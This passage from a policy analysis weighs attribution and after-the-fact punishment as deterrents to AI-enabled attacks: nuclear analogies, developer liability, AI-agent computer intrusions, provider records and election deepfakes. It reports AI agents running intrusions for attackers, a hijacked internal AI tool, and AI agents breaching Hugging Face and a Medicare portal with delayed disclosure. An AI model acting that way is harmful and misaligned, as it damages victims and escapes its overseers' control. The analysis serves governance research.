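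The argument is persuasive for a deliberate handover but covers little else. In a reply to a reader, Press acknowledged that a rogue commander might one day obtain a bomb if Iran's government fell, and that the study hadn't assessed this danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), considers theft much more plausible than a handover, given a world stockpile of about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, adds that the material might come from an individual, such as the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan.

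Governments could punish a state for letting thieves take its nuclear material. That might encourage states to guard it better, which is one of Levi's aims in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*. But it would also give a state that had lost material a reason to hide the loss, just when a warning could help others find the material.

The argument is even weaker for AI. Few states have bomb material, so a nuclear attack has a short list of suspects, but a group that wants to attack a power grid can rent or download a model without any state's help. The attribution rates may not apply to AI either, because terrorists often claim their attacks, while a group that plans further intrusions has good reason to stay hidden.

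A treaty could instead punish the state where the attackers live if it fails to stop or extradite them. This would work best against a government that can find them and has something to lose. A weak government may be unable to find them, and punishing a powerful one can hurt the states that impose the penalty. Some governments accept the penalty rather than give up the attackers. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Taliban government of Afghanistan refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders despite American threats, and lost power within months.

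### Making the provider pay

AI companies are easier to reach than most sponsors because they have known owners and large assets. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes strict liability for developers of the most advanced AI, with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. But nobody can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or stops the courts from working. To deal with this judgment-proof problem, Weil would use *punitive damages*, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Developers would pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

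In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million.

Punitive damages for accidents that reveal a catastrophic risk work only if those accidents are much more common than catastrophes. According to Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, if there are 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If insurers would cover $2 billion, the limit is $2 trillion. With only ten accidents per catastrophe, the limit falls to $20 billion. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies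 might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. A terrorist group's first successful use of a model could also itself be the catastrophe.

American law would have to change too. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. In Weil's example, the punitive award is 200 times the ordinary damages. Estimating the 0.2% would be hard, but Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates before they have seen how the system fails.

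Compulsory insurance puts an insurer's money at stake, but it can make the insured party less careful. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't check how well the company trains its staff, the company may spend less on training because the insurer would pay for an accident. Without insurance, the company would have its own $200 million at risk. Cover may also be hard to find. *The coverage gap* reports that major insurers want to exclude AI from their policies because they have little data and fear that many losses would occur together, although some specialist insurers think they can price the risk.

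A more basic objection, from Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is that developers who fear lawsuits have a reason not to investigate or disclose new dangers, even though society relies heavily on them to discover those dangers. A state that hides a theft of uranium has a similar incentive. Ramakrishnan supports negligence claims but thinks liability after harm is not enough by itself, and wants governments or neutral experts to check developers' safety work beforehand.

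Provider liability also has gaps that matter for an international agreement. Weil accepts that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in their country, and that governments generally have legal immunity. A state that attacks with its own model would therefore be largely protected from such lawsuits. If terrorists modify a model that anyone can download, Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold its developer liable, but the developer could not interrupt their use of the model.

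Where a provider controls access, holding it liable could discourage attacks by strangers, even though the strangers themselves aren't punished. A provider that expects to pay for a blackout has a reason to watch for customers trying to cause one. The threat of punishing the provider later would then lead to real-time monitoring rather than replace it.

### When more people can do great harm

Even a penalty that deters almost everyone may leave too much risk if enough people are capable of an attack. Suppose that, without penalties, one in 1,000 capable people would attempt a devastating attack in a given year. Suppose also that penalties deter all of these people except the one in 100,000 capable people who would attempt it whatever the penalty.

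| People capable of an attack | Attempts a year without penalties | Attempts a year with penalties | Chance of at least one attempt a year with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | About 63% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% |

Penalties prevent 99% of attempts in every row, but an attempt is still almost certain each year when a million people are capable of one. Harsher penalties or faster attribution would not help, because everyone who still attacks ignores both. Other measures would have to stop about 99% of the remaining attempts to reduce the yearly chance of a successful attack to 10%.

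These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Many people who try would also fail, even with an AI system's help. But making attacks easier could increase both the number of capable people and the share of them who can't be deterred. When an attack requires years of training and a well-equipped laboratory, most people who can carry it out have careers to lose. If AI supplies the expertise, people with less to lose may be able to attack too. According to Slabe, AI companies' safety frameworks treat help with biological and chemical weapons as a threshold that their systems are approaching.

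This problem is much smaller for attacks that only governments can carry out, because there are about 200 states and cheaper AI doesn't create more of them. An agreement can therefore rely more on later punishment for an operation that needs a state's resources than for one a small group could carry out with a rented model.

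## Computer intrusions: damage in hours, attribution in weeks or months

An operator using a rented or downloaded AI model can now gain control of a network within hours, and the network's owner may need months to find out who did it. How much that delay matters depends on what the intruder wants, because spying, stealing money, interrupting a service and destroying something do harm at different speeds.

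### Four harm timelines

| Intrusion | When most of the harm occurs | What the victim can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Over weeks to years, as the intruder copies files | Its defences and passwords | Lost secrecy |
| Theft of money | Within minutes of the first transfer | Losses that somebody freezes, returns or insures | The thief's use of the rest |
| Disruption | Until the service returns, often days later | The service, and most financial losses | Missed deadlines and treatment |
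| Destruction | Within hours | Goods and machines that money can replace | Lives and unique records |

Espionage is usually the slowest kind of intrusion. *China-linked hackers targeting UK infrastructure within days of vulnerabilities being exposed* (Ward, 2026) describes an intruder who, according to the American security company CrowdStrike, kept access to a network for 22 months. A victim that finds such an intruder in the first month loses far fewer files, but it can't make the copied ones secret again. A stolen negotiating position is useful only until the talks are over, but a population's identity records stay useful for decades.

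Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. They moved most of it out within about twenty minutes, according to Delo's *Kako so iz kripto borze Binance ukradli 6,34 milijarde dolarjev* (2026), although they had been preparing since June. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The exchange promised to cover its customers' losses, so they can be repaid in full even if the thieves keep the other $3.5 billion.

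The harm from disruption grows until the service returns. An attack on the European Commission, the EU's executive, disrupted internal systems for ten days, including those for payslips and medical reimbursements, according to a Politico report cited in The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). The Commission itself had switched off several applications as a precaution. Canadian and British officials did the same after attacks in November. How long an outage lasts therefore depends partly on how soon the victim is confident its systems are safe.

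A short disruption can also destroy supplies. In autumn 2026, hackers attacked supermarket refrigeration in about ten European countries, and shops had to throw away large amounts of food, according to *Comisia Europeană, vizată de un atac cibernetic asistat de inteligența artificială* (Comănescu, 2026). A shop whose freezers fail overnight loses its stock even if engineers restart them by morning. Money can replace the food, but it couldn't undo the harm if a hospital lost blood that a patient needed that night.

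### How much AI has shortened the timelines

On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, free software that connects AI models to hacking tools so that AI agents can carry out much of an intrusion. Its developer presented it as a tool for security testing. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the FBI said that various attackers had been using it since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as an administrator's powers, in under three hours. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Microsoft gave the same figure for "several cases" involving one Chinese-aligned group, Storm-0940.

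Intruders were already getting faster before such tools appeared. An investigator at SANS, a security training organisation, recalls intrusions a decade ago that took three to six months to work through. CrowdStrike found that by 2023 intruders needed an average of 79 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to others, and that the fastest needed about seven. These figures measure different stages, so the difference between them doesn't show how much AI contributed.

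AI's effect on the number of victims is clearer. Starting on 17 October, a Chinese-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the group compromised about 140 of them in 11 days. CrowdStrike was only moderately confident about some of those intrusions, and it confirmed further activity inside just nine networks. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a human hacker typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended.

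Google published its own report on 16 November. According to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), in at least one case attackers had turned a newly released software fix into a working attack within hours, without human help. Google's researchers had not seen this before. Another Google analyst, Rohit Nambiar, told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. Both statements can be true if a person still chose the targets. The operator in Google's case apparently did so by concentrating on French websites.

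Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but in its view the tools exploit familiar weaknesses and make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving attackers new powers (IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026)). In the first half of 2026, 88% of the intrusions CrowdStrike observed through publicly disclosed flaws came within 48 hours of disclosure, but its researchers said this pattern predated the use of the most advanced AI to find flaws (Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026)).

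So far, AI has shortened the time intruders need before they can do damage more than the time the damage itself takes. The final transfers in a theft already took minutes, and a freezer warms at the same rate whether a person or an AI agent switches it off. But defenders have less time to notice an intruder before the damage starts, and more defenders face intrusions at the same time.

### From the first intrusion to a name

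The table gives the first public attribution in eight cases, as of early December 2026.

| Operation | Start | Detection | First public attribution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (espionage with Claude) | By Sep 2025 | Mid-Sep 2025 | 13 Nov 2025, Chinese state-sponsored group (Anthropic) | About 2 months from detection |
| Midnight Blizzard (espionage with Claude) | Dec 2025 | By Jul 2026 | Aug 2026, Russian-linked group (Microsoft) | About 8 months from start |
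| South Korean banks (data theft) | Late Sep 2026 | By 6 Oct | 7 Oct, probably one person in China (CrowdStrike) | About 2 weeks from start |
| Vapor Panda (espionage) | 17 Oct 2026 | By 29 Oct | 29 Oct, Chinese-linked group (CrowdStrike) | 12 days from start |
| Binance (theft) | Jun 2026 | 29 Oct, when the money left | 31 Oct, North Korea (FBI) | 2 days from theft, about 5 months from start |
| European Commission | Oct 2026 | 22 Oct | No official attribution | At least 42 days from detection |
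| Canadian export portal | Unknown | 25 Nov 2026 | None | – |
| British pensions department | Unknown | 26 Nov 2026 | None | – |

In four of the five cases with a named culprit, a company made the first attribution. In the fifth, the Binance theft, the FBI did so in two days, whereas it had taken five days to attribute the Bybit theft in 2025. Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) says the FBI linked the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a line of North Korean operations that steal cryptocurrency. Recognising familiar methods probably saved time, as it had in the Sony case. North Korea denied involvement.

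Binance is also a doubtful example of an AI-run attack. The day after the theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence that the thieves had used AI. Binance later reported that they had hijacked one of its internal AI tools to reach other engineers' computers. But the thieves spent much of the five months deceiving employees, including one who sat through fake job interviews. Binance found and replaced an infected laptop in June, though by then the intruders had learned who worked on its wallets.

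The Commission took longer to disclose its intrusion, which it detected on 22 October, confirmed internally four days later and made public only on 19 November, after Politico had broken the story. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying of attribution, "I will not go there". On 23 November, Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported that the Commission suspected a Chinese-backed group and that the attack was still under way. The same day, the Commission told users of its EU Academy website that the intruders had taken names and email addresses, according to Associated Press' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026).

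In early December four EU officials again blamed a Chinese-backed group, but only anonymously. UNN's *IT system outage paralyzed the European Commission amid a cyberattack* says they cited the attack's sophistication and the use of ARTEX. The use of ARTEX is weak evidence, because anyone can download it, and iTnews reports that extortion gangs use it too. If Chinese agencies and criminals were equally likely to use ARTEX, finding it would not change the odds that one rather than the other was responsible.

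Canada and Britain have not named anyone responsible for the intrusions into their government systems. Canada's foreign ministry learned on 25 November that its export controls portal had been breached, restored the service on 28 November and disclosed the breach on 30 November. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* adds that officials had seen unauthorised activity across government networks for several weeks. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion on the night of 26 November. It confirmed a deliberate attack on 28 November, when several services were still offline (Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that the attack appeared to be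 AI-enabled, but he did not say who was responsible.

A few weeks of silence is normal, given the median of seven months in the older cases, but politics may prolong it for the Commission. In late November the EU dropped a proposal that would have let it designate a whole country as a cyber threat, partly for fear of Chinese trade retaliation, according to Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* (2026). France had blamed Iran for the refrigerator attacks by 10 November, according to a headline carried on The Standard's *Cyberattacks on Shue Yan University expose data of 700 users*. The Paypers dates the French attacks to October, so the accusation came at most about 40 days after they began. Governments quickly named two states that autumn, North Korea and Iran. Both were already under heavy sanctions, so naming them put little trade at risk. That pattern rests on only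 two cases, and the Commission's investigators may have lacked evidence.

Better tools could speed up the forensic part of attribution. The FBI's cyber strategy, which CyberScoop quotes, includes using AI to map attackers' equipment and "support attribution". But quick attribution doesn't ensure a penalty. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven operations that investigators had attributed to states. It judges the technical attribution comparatively strong in all of them, but legal consequences and compensation close to absent.

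### What provider records added

When an attacker rents a model, the provider may learn of the intrusion before the victims do. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, noticed suspicious use of its coding assistant by a group it calls GTG-1002. It spent about ten days mapping the operation and closing accounts, and in November it publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic later said it "disrupted" the campaign "in November 2025", apparently using the date of the announcement. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six strategic decisions per campaign. An investigator with the provider's records could therefore examine most of the operation in one place.

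The Midnight Blizzard campaign lasted much longer. The group, which the United States and Britain have linked to Russia's SVR, used Claude from December 2025 to August 2026 against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The Insider reports that the group emptied email accounts at at least two makers of drone components and stole a North African database of more than 300,000 identity records. Microsoft described one of the group's techniques in July and linked it to Midnight Blizzard in August. Anthropic published its findings in September, including details Microsoft had not given.

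Anthropic's records showed a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and choice of targets were typical of Russian state espionage. Attributing the campaign to Russia also relied on what others had already published about the group, which matched the activity. Having the records didn't end the campaign early, since a provider can hold evidence of a violation for months without anyone recognising it.

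OpenAI's own agents are a cleaner test, because the company was both provider and operator and didn't have to identify a customer behind a false identity. Its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI had traced the attack to them by 20 July, nine days after it began. But an OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and the company told Australia only on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI may have overlooked the access for most of that time, or known about it and waited. Either way, a treaty that only required providers to keep records would not have shortened the delay. The treaty would also have to require providers to search those records and report violations by a deadline.

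Records can also point to an innocent party. Google found criminals breaking into companies' cloud accounts, running AI models at the owners' expense and reselling the access through underground shops. If someone used a stolen account in an attack, the provider's records would name the company that owned the account. The Vanguard USA describes an operation, observed by Amazon, that used stolen access to AI models to look for more access to steal.

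In the South Korean case, the useful records were on the attacker's side. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server where the attacker had left AI session histories open to view. In one session, the attacker had typed personal details, including a username and a city. As suggested earlier, AI agents may leave fewer traces of human habits in a victim's network, but they write long logs of what their operator asked for, which a careful operator will delete or hide better.

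### Which intrusions later punishment can deter

Punishment after the fact works best against intrusions that disrupt a service. Once the service returns, the victim can add up its losses, and the attacker usually gains little more. A penalty months later can still outweigh the attacker's gain, provided the parties treat a campaign against 140 organisations as one violation. A later penalty isn't enough where lives depend on the service, as with emergency calls.

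Whether punishment deters theft depends on the thief. A criminal the police can arrest has something to lose, but North Korea gained up to $3.5 billion from Binance and has few further sanctions to fear. Freezing stolen money is more promising because it doesn't require attribution. The National reported that about $3 billion had been frozen by 30 October, the day before the FBI named anyone. Most of the money left in about twenty minutes, so even an hour's hold on unusually large transfers might have saved more, if the thieves couldn't also switch off the hold.

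Espionage is the hardest to deter with after-the-fact punishment, because the spy keeps the secrets after being caught. In the earlier repeated-game example, suppose that stolen knowledge is worth 1 a month indefinitely and the thief's monthly discount factor is 0.95. If attribution takes eight months, as it did for Midnight Blizzard, the penalty must be about 1.51 a month. If it takes 12 days, as it did for Vapor Panda, the required penalty falls by roughly a third, to about 1.02. Even with instant attribution, the penalty would have to be as large as the gain. Governments have seldom imposed anything like that for spying. To stop AI-run espionage, an agreement would have to provide for interrupting it while it is under way.

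Whether punishment can replace monitoring for destructive attacks depends on what they destroy. If an attack would spoil food, the threat of having to pay for it can deter a state that has assets abroad and cares about losing them. If an attack could kill people, the threat of a much heavier penalty may still deter most states, as it may have done so far. But the attack is over in hours, and no attribution in the table came that quickly, so a country that can't accept even one such attack can't rely on punishment alone.

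### When the operator runs its own model

An operator that runs a downloaded model on its own machines leaves no provider records. The FBI found that Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family, were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX it analysed. DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download, although an attacker may also rent them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says Vapor Panda may have run models on its own equipment, which would also have cut its costs.

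CrowdStrike still named Vapor Panda within 12 days. It had tracked the group's servers and malware since 2021, and it recovered transcripts of an operator instructing the agents in Chinese. Investigators can therefore sometimes attribute an attack even when provider records are missing, if the attacker is a known group that makes mistakes. A new group would be harder to recognise. Attackers' AI tools still leave traces in code and network traffic, but Google's researchers expect the tools to become harder to detect.

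The larger loss is that no provider can notice the operation, close the account or warn other victims. How much this weakens the threat of punishment depends on the kind of intrusion. Victims notice a blackout or an emptied wallet anyway, so only the chance of correct attribution falls. If that chance halved, the penalty would have to double to deter as much. A victim of espionage may never notice, so the chance of detection falls too. If both chances halved, the penalty would have to quadruple.

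## Election influence: attribution before or after the vote

Unlike a network repair, an election happens on a fixed date. Voters can take an influence operation into account if investigators expose it before then. After the vote, governments can still punish the culprit but can rarely change who won.

Some of the harm from election influence comes before polling day, because many people vote early. In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, more than 61 million people voted before polling day, according to NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026). A warning issued the night before would have come too late for them.

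An agreement would also have to say whose influence it forbids. A ban on states covertly using AI to sway each other's elections would not cover the nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly from Republican sponsors, described in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible, and came from his opponent's campaign. To prove a violation, investigators would therefore have to show both that a video was fake and that a foreign state was behind it.

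### Eight operations and their polling days

| Operation | Reached voters | First official attribution | Polling day | Attribution relative to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, stolen Democratic emails | 22 Jul 2016 | 7 Oct 2016, Russia | 8 Nov 2016 | 32 days before |
| US, Russian social media campaign | From 2014 | 6 Jan 2017, Russia | 8 Nov 2016 | 59 days after |
| US, threatening emails | 20 Oct 2020 | 21 Oct 2020, Iran | 3 Nov 2020 | 13 days before |
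| Slovakia, fabricated audio | 28 Sep 2023 | None | 30 Sep 2023 | – |
| US, Georgia video | 31 Oct 2024 | 1 Nov 2024, Russia | 5 Nov 2024 | 4 days before |
| US, Arizona video | 4 Nov 2024 | 4 Nov 2024, Russia | 5 Nov 2024 | 1 day before |
| Romania, TikTok campaign | About 10 Nov 2024 | 4 Dec 2024, files pointing to Russia | 24 Nov 2024 | 10 days after |
| US, Talarico videos | 20 Oct 2026 | None found before the vote | 3 Nov 2026 | – |

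In 2016 CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence for hacking the Democratic Party almost four months before the government did. The Obama administration hesitated partly because it feared appearing to help Hillary Clinton. Its statement of 7 October competed for attention with a recording, released the same day, of Donald Trump boasting about groping women. The statement didn't mention the social media campaign, which intelligence agencies described publicly only in January 2017. Prosecutors charged 13 Russians over that campaign 465 days after the vote, and 12 military intelligence officers over the hacking 612 days after it.

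American officials were much faster in later elections. In 2020 they took about a day to blame Iran for emails that threatened Democratic voters in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. In 2024 a video of a supposed Haitian immigrant planning to vote several times in Georgia began circulating one afternoon. ABC News' *FBI links video falsely depicting voter fraud in Georgia* reports that federal agencies attributed it to Russia the next day, to stop it from spreading unchecked for days. They attributed a video about fraud in Arizona on the evening it appeared, according to ABC News' *Federal agencies say Russia and Iran are ramping up influence campaigns*. The officials were only warning the public, so they didn't need evidence fit for a court or support from allies.

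Slovakia had even less time. Two days before its election, someone released a recording in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. Both quickly said it was fake, but Slovak law restricts campaign coverage in the last 48 hours. Šimečka's party came second, and nobody has publicly proved who made the recording.

An election can also change who decides on the penalty. Suppose a government would gain 100 if a friendly candidate won an election in another country, and thinks its operation will raise that candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Its expected gain is 5. If the chance of punishment is 9%, as in the grid example, a penalty of about 56 deters it. But if the friendly candidate would never punish it, punishment is possible only in the 45% of cases in which the other candidate wins, so the penalty must rise to about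 123. This may overstate the problem, because a president doesn't control every penalty. American prosecutors brought the 2018 charges under Trump, the candidate the Russian campaign had favoured.

### The American midterms of 2026

On 20 October 2026, an X account created the month before posted two videos that falsely accused Talarico of sexual assault. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that a network of 15 apparent bots shared the post immediately, and that three accounts with large followings reposted one of the videos about 12 hours later. That video had roughly 857,000 views within its first 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

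The video was exposed almost as quickly. *Fact Check* (2026), from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, called it fake on 21 October. Researchers at Clemson University and the companies Graphika and Alethea attributed it to Storm-1516, a Russian network. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that they link the network to Russian military intelligence. The network was identifiable because it often films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces, and because some of the accounts that spread the video had spread its earlier work. Meduza also reports that one post reached more than 1.3 million views. If that figure and the first-day count describe the same post, about two-thirds of its views came on the first day, so even a one-day attribution came after most of those views.

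The federal government was less forthcoming than in 2024. On 21 October, after receiving a classified report, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, accused Russia of a wider campaign. But Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, found no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or the cybersecurity agency CISA by the night before the vote. Shalev's newsletter is openly partisan, but other reporting fits the finding. Boston 25 News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* reports that CISA, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not answer questions about the new ones. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes a CNN report that federal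 channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016.

Private groups and companies therefore did most of the public attribution, with mixed results:

| Activity | Known start | Made public | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes of celebrities attacking Democrats | By early Sep 2026 | Early Sep, by Bot Blocker | Russia |
| About 100 articles under invented names | Jul 2025 | Early Oct 2026, by OpenAI | Iran |
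| More than 13,000 X accounts | Unknown | By mid-Oct 2026, by X | Iran, Russia and China |
| Fake accounts in five states | By 31 Aug 2026 | Late Oct 2026, by Cyabra | Nobody |
| Deepfakes of Canadian influencers | Unknown | Nov 2026, by McGill University | Nobody |

The Iranian articles were mostly about relations with the United States rather than the midterms, and had been appearing for about 15 months before OpenAI reported them. Help Net Security's *Scammers clone candidates’ voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026) reports that X described its three cases only as "suspected" foreign operations. The McGill researchers could say only that the influencer network was run from outside North America, possibly from east or south Asia, according to Head Topics' *McGill study finds 293 deepfake accounts viewed 20 million times*. As with computer intrusions, known networks that repeat their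 methods are the easiest to attribute.

### How much these operations change

View counts are a poor measure of influence. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Meduza, posts from the Russian bots behind the celebrity deepfakes can gain up to 200,000 views in an hour and then stop gaining them, with almost no likes or reposts, because the views are faked. Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, judged about one in nine posts on the six races it studied to be inauthentic. Yet real users received 99.8% of all views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*.

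Most fakes fail, but an operator can make many of them. Diena.lt's *„Politico“: Rusija patyliukais kuria melagienas, kurios pristatomos kaip žinios iš JAV* describes a Russian network whose videos rarely attract attention. But in February 2025, Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. shared one with millions of followers. It falsely claimed that the American aid agency had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine.

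People who see propaganda do not necessarily change their minds. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched a survey of American Twitter users with the posts from Russia's 2016 campaign that could have appeared in their feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, mostly people who already strongly identified as Republicans. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They did not study Facebook or the stolen emails, which dominated the news for weeks and may have mattered more.

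After the 2024 election, American intelligence agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered, according to unnamed sources quoted in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). CNA reports that foreign efforts in 2026 also appeared minimal. Talarico won, but this doesn't prove that the video had no effect, since he might have won by more without it.

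A rough calculation shows why a fake is unlikely to change a result unless the vote is very close. Suppose its 800,000 views come from 400,000 people, a fifth of whom can vote in the state concerned. If five million people vote and the margin is one percentage point, or 50,000 votes, about 25,000 people would have to switch sides to reverse the result. That is almost a third of the 80,000 voters who saw the fake. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Reversing that margin would have taken 269 switches, or about 0.3% of 80,000 voters.

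AI could raise the share of people who switch, especially if it talks with voters instead of showing them a video. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that the AI systems changed people's behaviour as well as their stated opinions.

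Votes may be harder to win than donations. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigning and estimated that canvassing, calls and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Tripling an effect close to zero would change little. In a real campaign, voters can also ignore the AI, and the other side will respond, perhaps with its own AI. The experiment suggests that AI could become a serious danger if it reaches many undecided voters in private conversations, but it doesn't show that AI has changed any election result.

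Some operations can affect an election without changing anyone's preference. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, told KPBS that late posts are meant more to stir anger or fear and so affect turnout. False information about where or when to vote can also keep people from voting.

### Exposure as a remedy in itself

Officials can expose an operation by saying that its content is false or by saying who made it, and the first is often quicker. Georgia's secretary of state called the 2024 video "obviously fake" on the evening it appeared, before anyone in Washington had officially blamed Russia. But the Democratic emails released in 2016 were largely genuine, so there was little to correct, and the only useful thing officials could tell voters was that a foreign government had stolen the emails.

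Corrections reduce false beliefs more reliably than they repair opinions of a candidate. Porter and Wood (2021) tested corrections in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and they reduced false beliefs in all four countries. Most of the effects were still measurable more than two weeks later, which is longer than the time between the Talarico video and polling day. In experiments by Thorson (2016), however, false accusations continued to lower people's opinion of a politician even after those people had accepted the correction.

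Naming the source can help too. Nassetta and Gross (2020) showed people misleading election videos from the Russian broadcaster RT. A label identifying RT as Russian state media reduced the videos' effect, but only when it was prominent enough to notice. Government statements, similarly, may not reach the people who saw the fake. A week after the Talarico video appeared, X had suspended the original account, but copies with hundreds of shares were still online.

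Exposing an obscure fake can also give it a larger audience. Suppose 50,000 people see a video and 10%, or 5,000, believe it. If an official warning draws the attention of two million more people to the video, and 1% of them believe it instead of the warning, it gains 20,000 new believers. Officials should therefore usually ignore a fake that only bots are sharing, and act once real people with large followings pick it up. In the Talarico case, officials had about 12 hours to prepare before that happened.

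Operators can also imitate the warnings. Days before the 2024 vote, the FBI disowned two videos that falsely carried its name, one of which announced arrests for ballot fraud (Engadget's *FBI warns voters about inauthentic videos relating to election security* (2024)). An operator that mainly wants voters to distrust the election may welcome some exposure, since news of foreign meddling can increase that distrust.

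### When the government wants to win

The officials who attribute an operation often serve a party that is standing in the election, so attribution can become a partisan issue even when the attack is real. This happened in 2020, after Iran sent emails telling Democrats to vote for Donald Trump or face the consequences. John Ratcliffe, Trump's director of national intelligence, announced that the emails were meant partly to damage Trump. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said his own briefing had suggested a more general aim of undermining confidence in the election.

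A government can also use an alleged attack to cast doubt on a defeat. In July 2026 Trump said in a televised address that China had tried to influence the 2020 election, which he lost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes that he gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election. Lawmakers feared that he would cite foreign cyberattacks to contest the midterms, according to the Romanian article *Rusia ar viza candidații democrați printr-o campanie de dezinformare*, which draws on Reuters. Trump said on election night that he would accept the results.

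A government may also stay silent for partisan reasons, declining to expose an operation that hurts its opponents. The public record doesn't show why federal agencies said so little about Russia in October 2026. Either politics or staff cuts could explain it. Opposition politicians who speak out instead are also suspected of partisanship. Republicans accused Warner and Himes of using the intelligence selectively, according to a UA.News summary of Politico's reporting.

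In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants, rather than ministers, has decided since 2019 whether to warn the public during a campaign about a threat to a federal election. The panel issued no warnings during the 2019 and 2021 elections, which suggests that impartial officials may set a high threshold. An agreement between states could require a similar panel in each country. An international body would be more independent, but it would have to reach a finding in days, and a mistaken accusation just before a vote would be as hard to undo as the influence operation itself.

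### Annulling the result

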